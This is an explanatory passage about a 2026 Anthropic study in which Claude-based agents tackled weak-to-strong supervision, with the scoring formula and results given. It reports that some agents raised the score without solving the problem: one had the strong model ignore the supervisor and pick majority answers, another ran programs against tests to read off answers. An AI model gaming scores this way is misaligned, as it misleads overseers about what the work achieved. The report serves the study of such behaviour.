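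In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on an open problem, which was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

score = (result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

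Two human researchers had reached a score of 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One had the strong model ignore the weak supervisor and choose the most common answer to each mathematics question, because that answer was usually right. Another ran programs against tests to read off the correct answers. The researchers spotted these tricks and disqualified the results.

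They then tried the agents' best method on tasks it hadn't been developed for, where it scored 94% in mathematics but 47% in programming. When they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. The 97% was measured correctly on small models, but a company that ran no further tests could have relied on a method that didn't help with the models it sells.
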